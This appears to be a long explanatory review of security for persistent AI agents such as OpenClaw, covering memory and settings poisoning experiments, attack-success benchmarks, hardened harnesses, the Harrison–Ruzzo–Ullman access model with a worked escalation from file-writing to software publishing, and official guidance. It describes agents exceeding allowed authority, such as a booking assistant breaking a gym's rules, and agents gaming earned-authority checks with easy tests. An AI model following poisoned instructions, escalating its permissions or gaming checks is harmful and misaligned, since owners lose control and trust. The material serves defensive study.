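Because the attacks work by changing files, Wang and colleagues tested a defense meant to protect those files. They added a passage to AGENTS.md telling the agent to show the user any proposed change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval before writing it. They then sent two matched sets of messages, one with the malicious changes from the main experiment and one with legitimate updates, such as a refund policy or a contact's details.

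| Model (April 2026) | Malicious changes accepted: before | After | Legitimate changes accepted: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Average | 87.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 6.2% |

The researchers see a fundamental conflict between learning and security, because the agent learns through the same files that attackers poison. The models could not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so protecting the files also stopped the agent from learning.

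The conflict is real, but this test exaggerates it because the protection was only an instruction to the model. Operating-system permissions did not change, so the agent could still write to every file, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16.8 per cent of the malicious cases. The instruction was in AGENTS.md, one of the files it was meant to protect.

The scoring method matters even more, because a change counted as accepted only if the file had actually changed. A proposal waiting for the owner's approval counted as blocked, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would have had no accepted changes in either set of messages. The drop in legitimate updates therefore mostly shows that the models followed the instruction. In daily use, the owner could have approved a new refund policy with a one-word reply, and the agent would have saved it.

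The legitimate and malicious messages both came through the owner's channel and had the same structure, so the models could tell them apart only by content. Before the protection was added, Opus 4.6 accepted every legitimate change and rejected almost a third of the malicious ones, which suggests that a good model can sometimes make this distinction.

It is unclear how owners would respond to the proposals. People approve too much when agents ask about commands, but these proposals are easier to judge because owners know whether they regularly issue bulk refunds. It is also unclear whether the instruction would work against attacks written to get around it, since the test reused malicious messages from the earlier experiment.

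Above all, the test does not show how well a real file permission would work. The agent could run under an account that cannot write to these files, while a separate program writes the changes the owner has approved. Unauthorised edits would then fail regardless of what the model had read, and the number of legitimate updates saved would depend on how often the owner answered approval requests. The restriction would have to cover the command line as well as the file tools. False entries would still get in if the owner approved them.

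### Hardened versions of OpenClaw

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with two related, hardened systems in June 2026. NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, runs the agent's tools under a different user account from its gateway, the program that receives messages and manages the agent. SeClaw goes further, with a sandbox, audits of skills and memory, and a way to restore earlier states.

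Their benchmark, SafeClawArena, contains 406 tasks. Of these, 100 involve malicious skills, 60 attack the agent's memory or settings, 146 test whether credentials leak, and 100 put instructions in documents the agent reads. Each task runs in a fresh container with fake credentials, and a program looks for those credentials in places they should not reach. For most memory attacks, the program checks whether the planted text survives a restart and affects the next conversation. The table gives the attack success rate over all tasks, with the rate for the 60 memory and settings tasks in brackets.

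| Model (June 2026) | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% (78.3%) | 68.5% (80.0%) | 29.6% (41.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% (76.7%) | 69.7% (71.7%) | 21.9% (30.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% (60.0%) | 55.2% (56.7%) | 52.2% (61.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% (53.3%) | 45.1% (40.0%) | 49.8% (61.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% (10.0%) | 20.2% (18.3%) | 20.9% (31.7%) |

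Overall attack success ranged from 20.2 to 69.7 per cent. SeClaw helped the two GPT models a great deal and made little difference to the others. On attacks against memory and settings, it did worse than plain OpenClaw with three of the five models, and with Opus 4.6 the attack success rate tripled. Niu and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result comes from the required fields in SeClaw's tools, which the model filled with real credentials. On OpenClaw, it wrote notifications as free text and left the credentials out.

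They also report that SeClaw's memory protection lowered the success of memory attacks by only about one point on average, and conclude that it fails to intercept them. But that average combines large changes in opposite directions. With GPT-5.4, successful attacks on memory and settings fell by 28 out of 60, and at most ten of those can be settings attacks. With Opus 4.6, they rose by 13. A company that chose SeClaw based on its average result could end up less safe, depending on its model.

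Ten of the tasks concern the settings file. In most of them, a skill changes the file so that commands run without approval, the agent becomes reachable from the internet, or the gateway no longer requires a login. Others schedule a job that keeps copying files out. These changes directly grant authority, as Copilot's approval setting did, and they last through every later session. Six of the ten attacks cannot work on SeClaw because it lacks the options they depend on. That alone seems to account for nearly all of SeClaw's ten-point average advantage over OpenClaw on the 60 tasks.

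The researchers tested OpenClaw 2026.3.12, which came out before the April fix to the settings tool. The fix might not have changed the results much, because it limits what the model can do through that tool, and in these tasks a skill alters the file instead.

Malicious plugins, programs the gateway loads into itself, succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with all five models, but never on SeClaw, which does not load plugins that come with skills. This matches the April results for scripts, since in both cases the harmful code runs without the model having to read it.

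### Poisoning through outside text alone

In October 2026, Li and colleagues fixed the main weakness of the April experiment by letting the attacker place text only in material that the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, a file or an email. Their benchmark has 150 cases that test whether such text gets into the agent's files or skills, 150 that start with poisoned files and test whether the agent acts on them, and 30 ordinary prompt injections.

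On OpenClaw, a stranger's text got into the agent's files 65.7 per cent of the time, and the agent acted on it 69.2 per cent of the time. Both rates are averages over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A stranger can therefore poison the files without using the owner's channel.

The percentages overstate the danger of an untried attack, though, because the researchers kept only the program-generated cases that had already worked in a trial on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 20 per cent of the cases generated for getting text in passed that trial. The higher percentages are still relevant, because a determined attacker can also rehearse on a private copy of OpenClaw and keep what works.

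The persona file, SOUL.md, was the easiest text file to poison on OpenClaw, at 71.1 per cent. The operating rules in AGENTS.md had the strongest effect once poisoned, at 77.8 per cent. A designer who protected only AGENTS.md would therefore leave SOUL.md, the easier target, exposed.

SeClaw did much better in this test, with average attack success rates of 13.0 and 10.5 per cent, but it completed far fewer of the users' ordinary tasks. In the cases about getting text in, it completed 52.8 per cent of those tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 78.5 per cent. SeClaw and the benchmark come from the same laboratory, SaFo Lab. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks on SeClaw succeeded less than 17 per cent of the time here, whereas SafeClawArena's attacks on its memory and settings succeeded 61.7 per cent of the time. The benchmarks use different tasks, so these results don't conflict, but a good result on one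 doesn't reliably predict a good result on the other.

### Remembering a claim without obeying it

Ma and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026 and proposed a way to ease the conflict between learning and protection. In their attacks, the agent reads an email, chat post, forum page or marketplace listing during one task, then carries out an unrelated task in a later session. Some attacks add a hidden recipient to outgoing messages, and others replace a source that the agent trusts. Against ordinary OpenClaw, 372 of 480 attempts (77.5 per cent) succeeded across Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus.

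Their design, ZoneClaw, lets the agent remember almost anything but separates remembering from authority. It divides memory into a fixed policy, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone, and it divides the agent into four roles:

1. An observer reads outside material and records claims in the untrusted zone, with their sources. It cannot take outward actions.
2. A gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and the trusted zone, and moves a claim into the trusted zone only if they support it.
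3. A planner breaks the user's request into steps, using only the policy and the trusted zone.
4. An executor carries out the steps, with the same limits on what it reads.

With ZoneClaw, 6 of the 480 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed the user's task in 458 trials. On Sonnet 4.6, the attacker's claims reached the untrusted zone in 119 of 120 trials, but none became trusted. In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted every harmless fact in all 30 trials. When the researchers removed the comparison with trusted material, most of the attackers' claims became trusted.

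This result is consistent with the April test, in which both kinds of message came from the owner's account, so no system could have sorted them by origin. ZoneClaw works because it records where a claim came from before that information is lost.

Like the April protection, however, it does not use operating-system permissions. The harness gives each role its own input and list of tools, and the gatekeeper is a model that reads the attacker's text. Attackers who knew the design failed in all 30 trials, which is encouraging, though 30 is a small number. The hardest case is a true claim that resembles an attack, such as a colleague's new email address. Nothing in the trusted zone can confirm it, and an attacker would send the same message. It seems best to ask the owner about such claims, since the owner can check them some other way.

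Owners can also make poisoning easier to find and reverse by keeping the workspace in a private Git repository, as OpenClaw recommends. Git preserves earlier versions of each file, and a copy on another machine would survive even a script that deleted the workspace. But these backups help only after someone notices the change, and the agent may take its first harmful action before then.

Controls outside the agent can limit that first action. Maiti describes nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, where a separate program holds the credentials and each agent can connect only to approved addresses. These controls don't depend on what the memory files contain. They would block the upload of credentials to an attacker's "backup location" but not the bulk refunds, because an agent that handles payments needs Stripe among its approved addresses.

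## Analysing permissions that can change: the Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman model

An access matrix shows who may do what at one moment. An OpenClaw skill that rewrites the settings file changes the matrix, and so does a developer who answers "don't ask again". A threat model therefore has to cover rights that an agent lacks now but could gain later.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no procedure can solve this problem for every possible system, though analysts can solve it for many particular ones.

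### A matrix and the commands that change it

The model starts with a finite list of rights, such as "read" and "own", and a finite list of commands. The state of the system at any moment is called a configuration and has three parts: S, the current subjects; O, the current objects, which include the subjects; and P, the access matrix. As in Lampson's table, the cell P[s, o] holds the rights of subject s over object o.

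A command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed sequence of operations, of which there are six kinds: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject, and destroy an object. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it with a friend:

```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
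  if "own" is in P[owner, file]
  then enter "read" into P[friend, file]
```

Commands contain no loops and cannot test whether a right is absent. The model does not fix the order in which commands run, so an analysis has to allow for every order. This lack of a fixed order suits agents well, since nobody can predict which tool an agent will call next.

### The safety question

The safety question is whether a given right can ever reach a cell that lacked it. A command "leaks" a right r if it enters r into a cell that did not contain it. A starting configuration is unsafe for r if some sequence of commands ends in such a leak, and safe otherwise.

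A leak in this sense isn't necessarily a fault, since every system in which people share files has leaks. If an owner can give anyone the right to read a file, the answer to the safety question is trivially "unsafe". Harrison and colleagues therefore advise first removing "reliable" subjects from the matrix, which are those who could pass the right on but are trusted by the analyst not to. For a coding agent, that would mean removing the developer, who can give the agent almost any right.

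This advice is risky when the developer also answers permission prompts. Fei and colleagues point out that earlier research assumed someone explicitly assigns the right to administer a policy, whereas in coding agents it comes with the right to answer a prompt. Even a fully trustworthy developer can save a rule broader than they intended. It is safer to keep these answers in the model as a command that the agent can trigger by asking for permission, and that adds whatever rule the harness offers to save.

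### Why no general procedure exists

The proof builds a computer out of an access matrix. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a current state. Harrison and colleagues translate it as follows:

1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
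2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself.
3. The machine's state becomes another such right, held by the subject at the head's position.
4. Each possible move becomes a command that checks for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
5. When the head moves past the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the Turing machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. A procedure that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no procedure can do.

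Some systems can imitate a universal machine, which runs any other machine's program. Even a procedure designed for one such system can't decide safety for all of its starting configurations.

The undecidability proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects. Agents can nearly provide this, because they can start sub-agents and write new files as they work. Real computers have finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but answering it may still be impractical. Even with no create commands, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. The known methods for solving it can take exponential time.

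### Systems that an analyst can decide

Researchers then looked for restrictions that make the safety question answerable. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) summarises several of the results below.

| Restriction | Can a procedure decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes, but the general problem is NP-complete |
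| Commands cannot create anything | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
| Commands cannot delete or destroy anything, and may test two rights | No |
| Commands cannot delete or destroy anything, and may test only one right | Yes |
| New subjects get no more rights than their creator, and no type of subject can create another type that could in turn create it | Yes |
| The system follows the take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to its size |

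Because the problem is NP-complete, an analyst can quickly check a proposed path to a leak, but no known method always finds one quickly. Commands limited to one operation are also too restrictive for most real systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

The restriction on creating subjects is more useful for agents. If a main agent can start only sub-agents with no more rights than its own, and they cannot start main agents, the design combines attenuation with a ban on circular creation. Following both rules makes the system easier to analyse and limits the damage a sub-agent can do.

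Take-grant systems draw the matrix as a graph, with an arrow for each set of rights that one party holds over another. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains that researchers developed the model in response to the 1976 result. It has four rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the "take" right over y can copy any right that y holds.
- **Grant:** a subject with the "grant" right over y can give y any right the subject itself holds.
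- **Create:** a subject can create something new, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

If the graph contains only subjects and they all cooperate, x can obtain a right over y exactly when some subject already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects that subject to x. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, because cooperating subjects can pass rights backwards through a node they create.

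An attacker who controls text that several agents read might bring about full cooperation, so the assumption may be less pessimistic than it seems. Snyder also studies theft, in which a subject acquires a right without any of the right's original holders granting it to anyone. Those holders may still take part in other ways, since someone could trick them into helping, like a confused deputy. Snyder then gives a way to find the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to spread. The designer of a system of agents could use it to find how many agents an attacker has to hijack or fool.

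The faster analysis limits what a designer can express. The grant rule lets a subject pass on any right it holds, so a designer cannot say that an agent may pass on "read" but never "pay", which is what a narrow delegation token is for. The original rules also leave out information that moves without any right being transferred. Bishop adds rules for this, such as one in which one subject writes to a shared file and another reads it. Two sub-agents could leak a contract this way while their rights stayed the same.

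Safety is also decidable in some systems closer to ordinary practice. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners control access to their own files. They give an algorithm that decides safety in the Graham–Denning scheme, a standard design of this kind, in time that grows with the cube of the input's size. The 1976 undecidability result applies to a much more general command language, in which a designer can write almost any rule.

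### Corrections to the 1976 proofs

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found errors in the original paper. One of them, which several textbooks had copied, concerns systems with one operation per command. The original proof ignored deletions because no command can test for a missing right. But under the paper's definition, a leak also occurs when a subject loses a right and then regains it, which requires a deletion. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the problem is still NP-complete.

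Harrison and colleagues had also proposed a way to turn a question about one particular object into the general safety question. The method fails if one command destroys the object and another recreates it. Tripunitara and Li give the example of a configuration file, which many programs create if they don't find one. They used a different proof to show that the question about a particular object is undecidable too. The main proof had only a small, easily closed gap, for a machine that starts in its final state.

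They suggest a different definition of safety, which they believe Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman intended. Under this definition, a system is unsafe if a right can appear in a cell where it was absent at the start and still be there when the command finishes. This definition is better for most questions about agents, but it depends on where the analysis starts. If a company has just taken away an agent's right to publish code, the analysis should start from the matrix after that change, because otherwise regaining the right would not count as new. The 1976 definition is safer for secrets, because a command could grant access to a file, copy the file and withdraw the access before it finishes.

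### A worked example: the settings file and the task runner

This example is simplified from the flaws in Copilot and Kiro. An agent is allowed to write to all of a project's files. The harness loads its settings from one of them, and one setting lets the agent run commands without asking. The developer's account can read a key for publishing the company's software. The developer is trusted and has no row in the access matrix.

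| | Code | Settings | Task file | Command line | Publishing key | Package registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | write | write | write | | | |
| **Harness** | | load | | run | | |

"Load" means that a program acts on what a file contains. "Run" means bringing about commands without a person's approval, directly or through another program. The model tracks rights and not the contents of files, so the analysis assumes that an agent able to write a file will write the most harmful contents possible. Three rules then describe how the agent's rights can grow:

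1. If the agent can write a file that the harness loads as settings, it gains "run" on the command line.
2. If the agent has "run" on the command line, it gains "write" on the settings file and "read" on the publishing key, because commands run under the developer's account.
3. If the agent can read the publishing key, it gains "publish" on the package registry.

Write R₀ for the agent's rights at the start. Each round adds everything the rules allow:

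Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {every right that some rule gives when its conditions hold in Rₖ}.

The calculation stops when a round adds nothing. The table shows the new rights in each round for the original system and two variations.

| Round | Original system | No "write" on settings | No "write" on settings, but with a task runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | write: code, settings, task file | write: code, task file | write: code, task file |
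| 1 | run: command line | none | run: command line |
| 2 | read: publishing key | | write: settings; read: publishing key |
| 3 | publish: package registry | | publish: package registry |
| 4 | none | | none |

In the original system, an agent that starts with permission to edit project files can end up publishing the company's software. Removing the agent's right to write the settings file prevents this, because rule 1 no longer applies and the other rules depend on it.

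The last column adds a task runner, a second program that loads the task file and runs the commands in it. This adds a fourth rule, that if the agent can write a file the task runner loads, the agent gains "run" on the command line. The path to the registry is open again, although nobody has changed the agent's own permissions. The repair had also taken away the agent's right to write the settings file, and the agent regains that right.

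Moving the publishing key out of the developer's account would be a more robust repair. The agent could still reach the command line through the task runner, or through a third program that ran commands if someone later added one, but it could not publish from there.

The calculation always ends, because the table has a fixed number of cells and every round except the last fills at least one. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that a similar question about combinations of capabilities is equivalent to evaluating a program in a simple form of Datalog, a language of if-then rules for databases. Existing Datalog methods can therefore update the answer when the system changes instead of starting again, which helps if developers keep adding tools.

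The rules above only add rights. Leaving out deletions is harmless as long as every rule checks only that certain rights are present, because deleting a right then never makes a new action possible. Deny rules break this assumption, since deleting one can grant access. In Fei and colleagues' demonstration, a remote service gave the agent access to a file of secrets by deleting the rule that blocked it. An analyst can account for this by treating "no longer blocked" as a right that the agent might gain.

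Alternatively, the model itself can allow tests for absence. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, study an industry standard that grants access according to the attributes of users and resources. Their version has a finite pool of possible users and resources, and each command performs one operation, so safety is decidable, though it can be slow to establish. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every combination, but it comes close to its worst case when many attributes exclude one another, as when nobody may both prepare and authorize a pay cheque. Tan and colleagues consider such exclusions natural in real organisations.

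For a small project, the calculation is easy, and most of the work is writing down the rules. The middle column of the table is correct for the system described, but badly wrong if the developer's editor has a task runner that the analyst overlooked. Even without "run", the agent can do harm by writing bad code with the rights it has.

### The 2026 undecidability results for agents

Two papers from November 2026 prove that no general method can verify that an AI agent is safe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an agent as a loop in which the agent chooses a program, a computer runs it, and the output is added to the agent's context. A program counts as dangerous if it does the same thing as a known dangerous program, even if its code is different.

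An agent that runs a program p and, if p ever finishes, runs a dangerous program q is unsafe if and only if p finishes. For some programs, no algorithm can determine on which inputs that happens. The agent's own plan is simple, so the difficulty comes from the tool. Shi and colleagues used a similar agent in their earlier proof, one that simulates a machine and performs a forbidden deletion only if the machine halts.

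Franco and Gershenson also show that a list of approved tools does not help if it includes an interpreter, because the interpreter can receive the dangerous program as data. IBM's testers found this weakness in practice when they used approved commands to start programs that were not on the list. A filter also cannot block every dangerous program without blocking some harmless ones. An overly strict filter is still possible, and may be a good trade-off for an agent with payment rights.

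These proofs assume that running time, the size of stored values or the length of the context has no limit. If all three are limited and a program can recognise the danger (the deletion of a certain file, say), safety becomes decidable. It may still be out of reach in practice. Suppose the context holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B. A tester who can only observe the agent's choices may need

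(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

observations to be certain. With ten entries and ten possible values for each, that is already more than ten billion. Reading the agent's full description does not solve the problem, which remains PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI assistant writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. It can confirm every violation of a rule such as "never open the safe" by running the program and waiting, but it cannot confirm every case of compliance, because a program that has behaved well for a million steps may open the safe on the next one.

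Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a certificate of its safety would prove the conjecture. A time limit makes such questions decidable, but any checker that is always right must run for almost the whole limit on some programs.

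Pérez-Acle cautions that the theorems concern the worst case and do not imply that deployed agents fail. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstacle was typical of programs built to defeat the checker, not of programs in general. A gatekeeper can also avoid classifying every program by allowing only those on a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse.

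Harrison and colleagues had made a similar point with an analogy from programming languages. No procedure can tell, for every grammar, whether it is ambiguous, yet designers routinely write grammars that a simple test shows to be unambiguous. Similarly, a designer can choose an agent's limits so that someone can check them.

In the middle column of the worked example, the agent never obtains "run", whatever its model does, so Franco and Gershenson's title is too sweeping. Their theorems rule out a general method for predicting which programs an agent will run, but a sandbox that keeps the publishing key out of reach does not need such a prediction. The theorems are a good reason to distrust claims that testing has shown that an agent with an unrestricted command line cannot misuse it.

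A correct calculation shows only whether the model is safe. Bishop calls a model "safe" if a right cannot spread in it, but a system is "secure" only if it also implements the model correctly. For example, a harness that compares file names incorrectly could let the agent write the settings file even though the matrix forbids it.

### When the agent changes after authorization

An agent can change while its row in the matrix stays the same. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, describe a coding agent that a user has authorized to find out why a test fails. The agent later saves untrusted output as a lasting rule, or replaces a local test routine with one that uses the network. It still has the permission that the user gave after judging an earlier version of it.

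Designers can respond by setting a fixed limit on the agent's authority, tying its permissions to an exact configuration, or asking for permission again after certain changes. The table applies each approach to four changes.

| Change | Fixed ceiling | Permission tied to a fingerprint | Fresh authorization after listed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects a spelling mistake in its instructions | It carries on | It stops | It carries on if the rules treat the edit as minor |
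| A stranger's text adds a false habit to its memory | It carries on, within the ceiling | It stops if the fingerprint covers memory | It stops if the system recognises the change as important |
| A remote tool starts doing more than its name suggests | It may exceed the ceiling | It carries on, because no local file changed | It carries on unless the system learns of the change |
| The task moves from testing code to publishing it | It carries on if the ceiling includes publishing | It carries on | It stops if the list includes this step |

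### A fixed ceiling with authority earned beneath it

In Zhang and Zhang's design, the user sets a ceiling B, the largest set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. The agent begins with a smaller set. At time t, the system may propose a new set of rights, and the agent receives

Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B.

The system can reduce the agent's authority at any time, but can increase it only if the agent meets conditions set in the grant, such as a record of successful work. Only the user can raise the agent's maximum authority, by issuing a new grant. For example, a grant might let a coding agent start with permission to edit and test, and later earn permission to push its work to one branch, but never to publish a release.

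Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent cannot exceed the ceiling if four conditions hold. The system must check every protected effect, each request must cover everything the action does, delegated authority must stay within the user's ceilings, and the agent must not be able to change the monitor. The remote tool in the table breaks the second condition. The Copilot and Kiro flaws would have broken the fourth.

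*L3M (2026)*, a harness for agents that extend themselves, applies a similar limit to groups of agents. An agent can issue grants to the agents it creates but never to itself, and the first agent's budget limits what all its descendants can spend. Both guarantees are theorems about checks in the code the system runs, which leaves less room for the system to be insecure when the model is safe.

The ceiling is hard to choose because a low one can stop the agent from finishing a job that turns out to need more authority, while a high one means the user accepts the risk of the worst the agent could do with all the authority it allows. Earned authority doesn't reduce that worst case when the agent can produce the evidence itself, for instance by writing easy tests and passing them. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge this and say that a tighter guarantee needs something the agent cannot supply, such as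 an independent evaluation or a person's fresh approval.

An agent's good record is also weak evidence that it will resist attack, because it may process a thousand legitimate invoices correctly and still follow the instructions in the first malicious one.

### Credentials bound to a fingerprint

A cryptographic hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different value, so a hash can serve as a fingerprint. If C₀ is the configuration that a person approved and Cₜ is the current one, the permission is valid only while

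hash(Cₜ) = hash(C₀).

*L3M* uses this method for approvals. An agent may edit a Makefile, which lists the commands for building a program, but only a person can approve it for use. The approval is a hash of the exact contents the person read, so any later edit cancels it. This would fix the weakness of a standing approval for `npm test`, which stays valid even after the agent edits the script that the command runs.

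The same idea can apply to an agent's credentials. *Agent Authenticator (2026)* proposes keeping an agent's keys in hardware and combining them with attestation and limited mandates that a person signs. Attestation is evidence about the environment the agent runs in. A service could use it to refuse an agent whose software no longer matches what the person approved. The proposal is designed to work with MCP and OAuth, so companies could adopt it in stages.

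A fingerprint treats every change alike. OpenClaw's agent may update its memory several times a day, and if the fingerprint included the memory, each update would cancel the agent's permissions. If it left the memory out, a poisoned note would go undetected. The fingerprint also does not cover anything stored elsewhere, such as the online "constitution" in the laboratory study Maiti describes.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the approved contents were safe. They could contain hidden text, which is as much a problem here as when an owner tags a GitHub issue.

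Fingerprints therefore work well for files that rarely change and have exact effects, such as scripts, permission rules and lists of tools, but poorly for memory.

### Fresh authorization after a change

Zhang and Zhang pair their ceiling with a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that leave a grant in force. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is within the ceiling. They describe six classes of change, including new tools, new sub-agents, edits to instructions or memory, and a new phase of the task.

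The phase of the task is a valuable addition because an agent can move from testing a program to releasing it with the same model, tools and files, so its fingerprint would still match. The consequences are different, though, and a person who was happy to let the agent run tests may want a say before it publishes anything.

The drawback is that the user has to answer more questions, and would probably grow as careless about them as about other permission prompts. It makes sense to ask when the agent gains a new tool or starts something irreversible, and to allow routine changes without asking.

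Existing systems seem to give little attention to how long permissions last. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes "stale authorization", in which a token remains valid after the consent behind it has ended. The survey found almost no work on retiring such tokens, recording which credential permitted which action, or reversing an agent's changes after its authority ends. Designers who want fresh authorization will therefore have to build much of it themselves.

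### Which edits to instructions matter?

A program can often work out what an edit to a settings file does, because a setting such as "run without approval" is either on or off. Instructions in ordinary language have no fixed set of effects to check. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance, since removing the word "not" can reverse a safety rule and rewriting a page of guidance on tone may change nothing that matters.

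Zhang and Zhang's test is whether the changed part can influence a protected action under the current grant. This is the right question, but it is hard to answer for text, because a model might apply a sentence to any task. The harmless writing convention in Ma and colleagues' experiment, for example, affected tasks that did not call for it. It is impractical to compare the agent's behaviour before and after an edit on every possible request, and a sample of ordinary requests could easily miss the one an attacker has in mind. A second model could judge each edit, but it might misread the text or follow an instruction hidden in it.

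A designer can avoid some of these judgements by looking at who made the edit and what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only draft messages for its owner to send can reasonably edit its own instructions, since the owner reads each draft. But if the agent can issue refunds, a note that the owner regularly refunds customers in bulk should need the owner's approval before it can affect a refund, even if it looks like an ordinary fact. The agent could still save the note at once and use it to answer questions, while a separate program kept it out of the input for any task that involves payments.

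## What official guidance asks a threat model to cover

Most companies will start from published advice rather than work out rules like these themselves. The main official document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 1 May 2026 with five other cyber agencies, two from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

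The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

### Five categories of risk

- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its keys and impersonates it. One example is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and not just those of the person asking.
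- **Design and configuration:** The organisation sets the system up badly. If it checks permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can later exploit a stale "allow" decision.
- **Behaviour:** The agent does something nobody intended, with or without an attacker. An agent told to maximise uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts.
- **Structure:** Faults spread through the connections between agents and tools, as when one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it.
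- **Accountability:** Long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it hard to establish what caused an action.

These categories are more useful for listing risks than for identifying the cause of a particular failure. The agencies' main example of a behaviour risk is an agent that installs software patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. This is an authority gap, because the insider had no right to delete the logs. A company that treated it as a behaviour problem might retrain the model and leave the agent's access unchanged.

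### The procurement agent

The agencies illustrate privilege risks with a hypothetical case:

1. An organisation lets an agent approve purchases and deal with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.
3. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. Through carefully worded requests, the attacker uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments.
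4. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays detection.

The agencies correctly call this a confused deputy, but the intersection rule is hard to apply here because the agent works autonomously and there may be no requesting user whose rights could limit it. The limit has to come from the task instead. For example, the payment service could refuse any payment that doesn't match an existing order from an approved supplier.

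Elsewhere in the document, the agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, a central authorization check on every request, and a person's approval before high-impact actions. With these measures in place, the compromised tool could still corrupt a draft approval, but someone would see the draft before any money moved. The agencies also recommend recording which tools the agent used and what information it retrieved, which would help an investigator trace the payment to the tool.

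### Agent identity and first uses

The agencies want each agent to be a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed. Credentials should expire when the job ends, and an agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call.

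A log can then show which agent acted, but not who it was acting for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers, is clearer on this point and recommends audit records that connect the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its result.

The agencies also ask for attestation that an agent is running "expected and unmodified code". Because this attestation doesn't cover the agent's memory, it would miss a poisoned note stored there.

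Organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, widen an agent's access in stages and reduce it after failures. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

But a low-risk task does not guarantee a low-risk agent, so an organisation needs to judge an agent by what it can reach as well as by its assignment. Cline's agent only sorted bug reports, yet it gave an attacker a route to the company's publishing credentials. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an assistant that, with no attacker involved, changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

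### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI's guide defines three measures for an agent. The agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm it can still cause with enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

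For example, an agent might summarise customer cases and draft replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send one alone. But it has already read the records, and they may leak through another permitted route, so the company also has to limit what the agent reads and where data can go.

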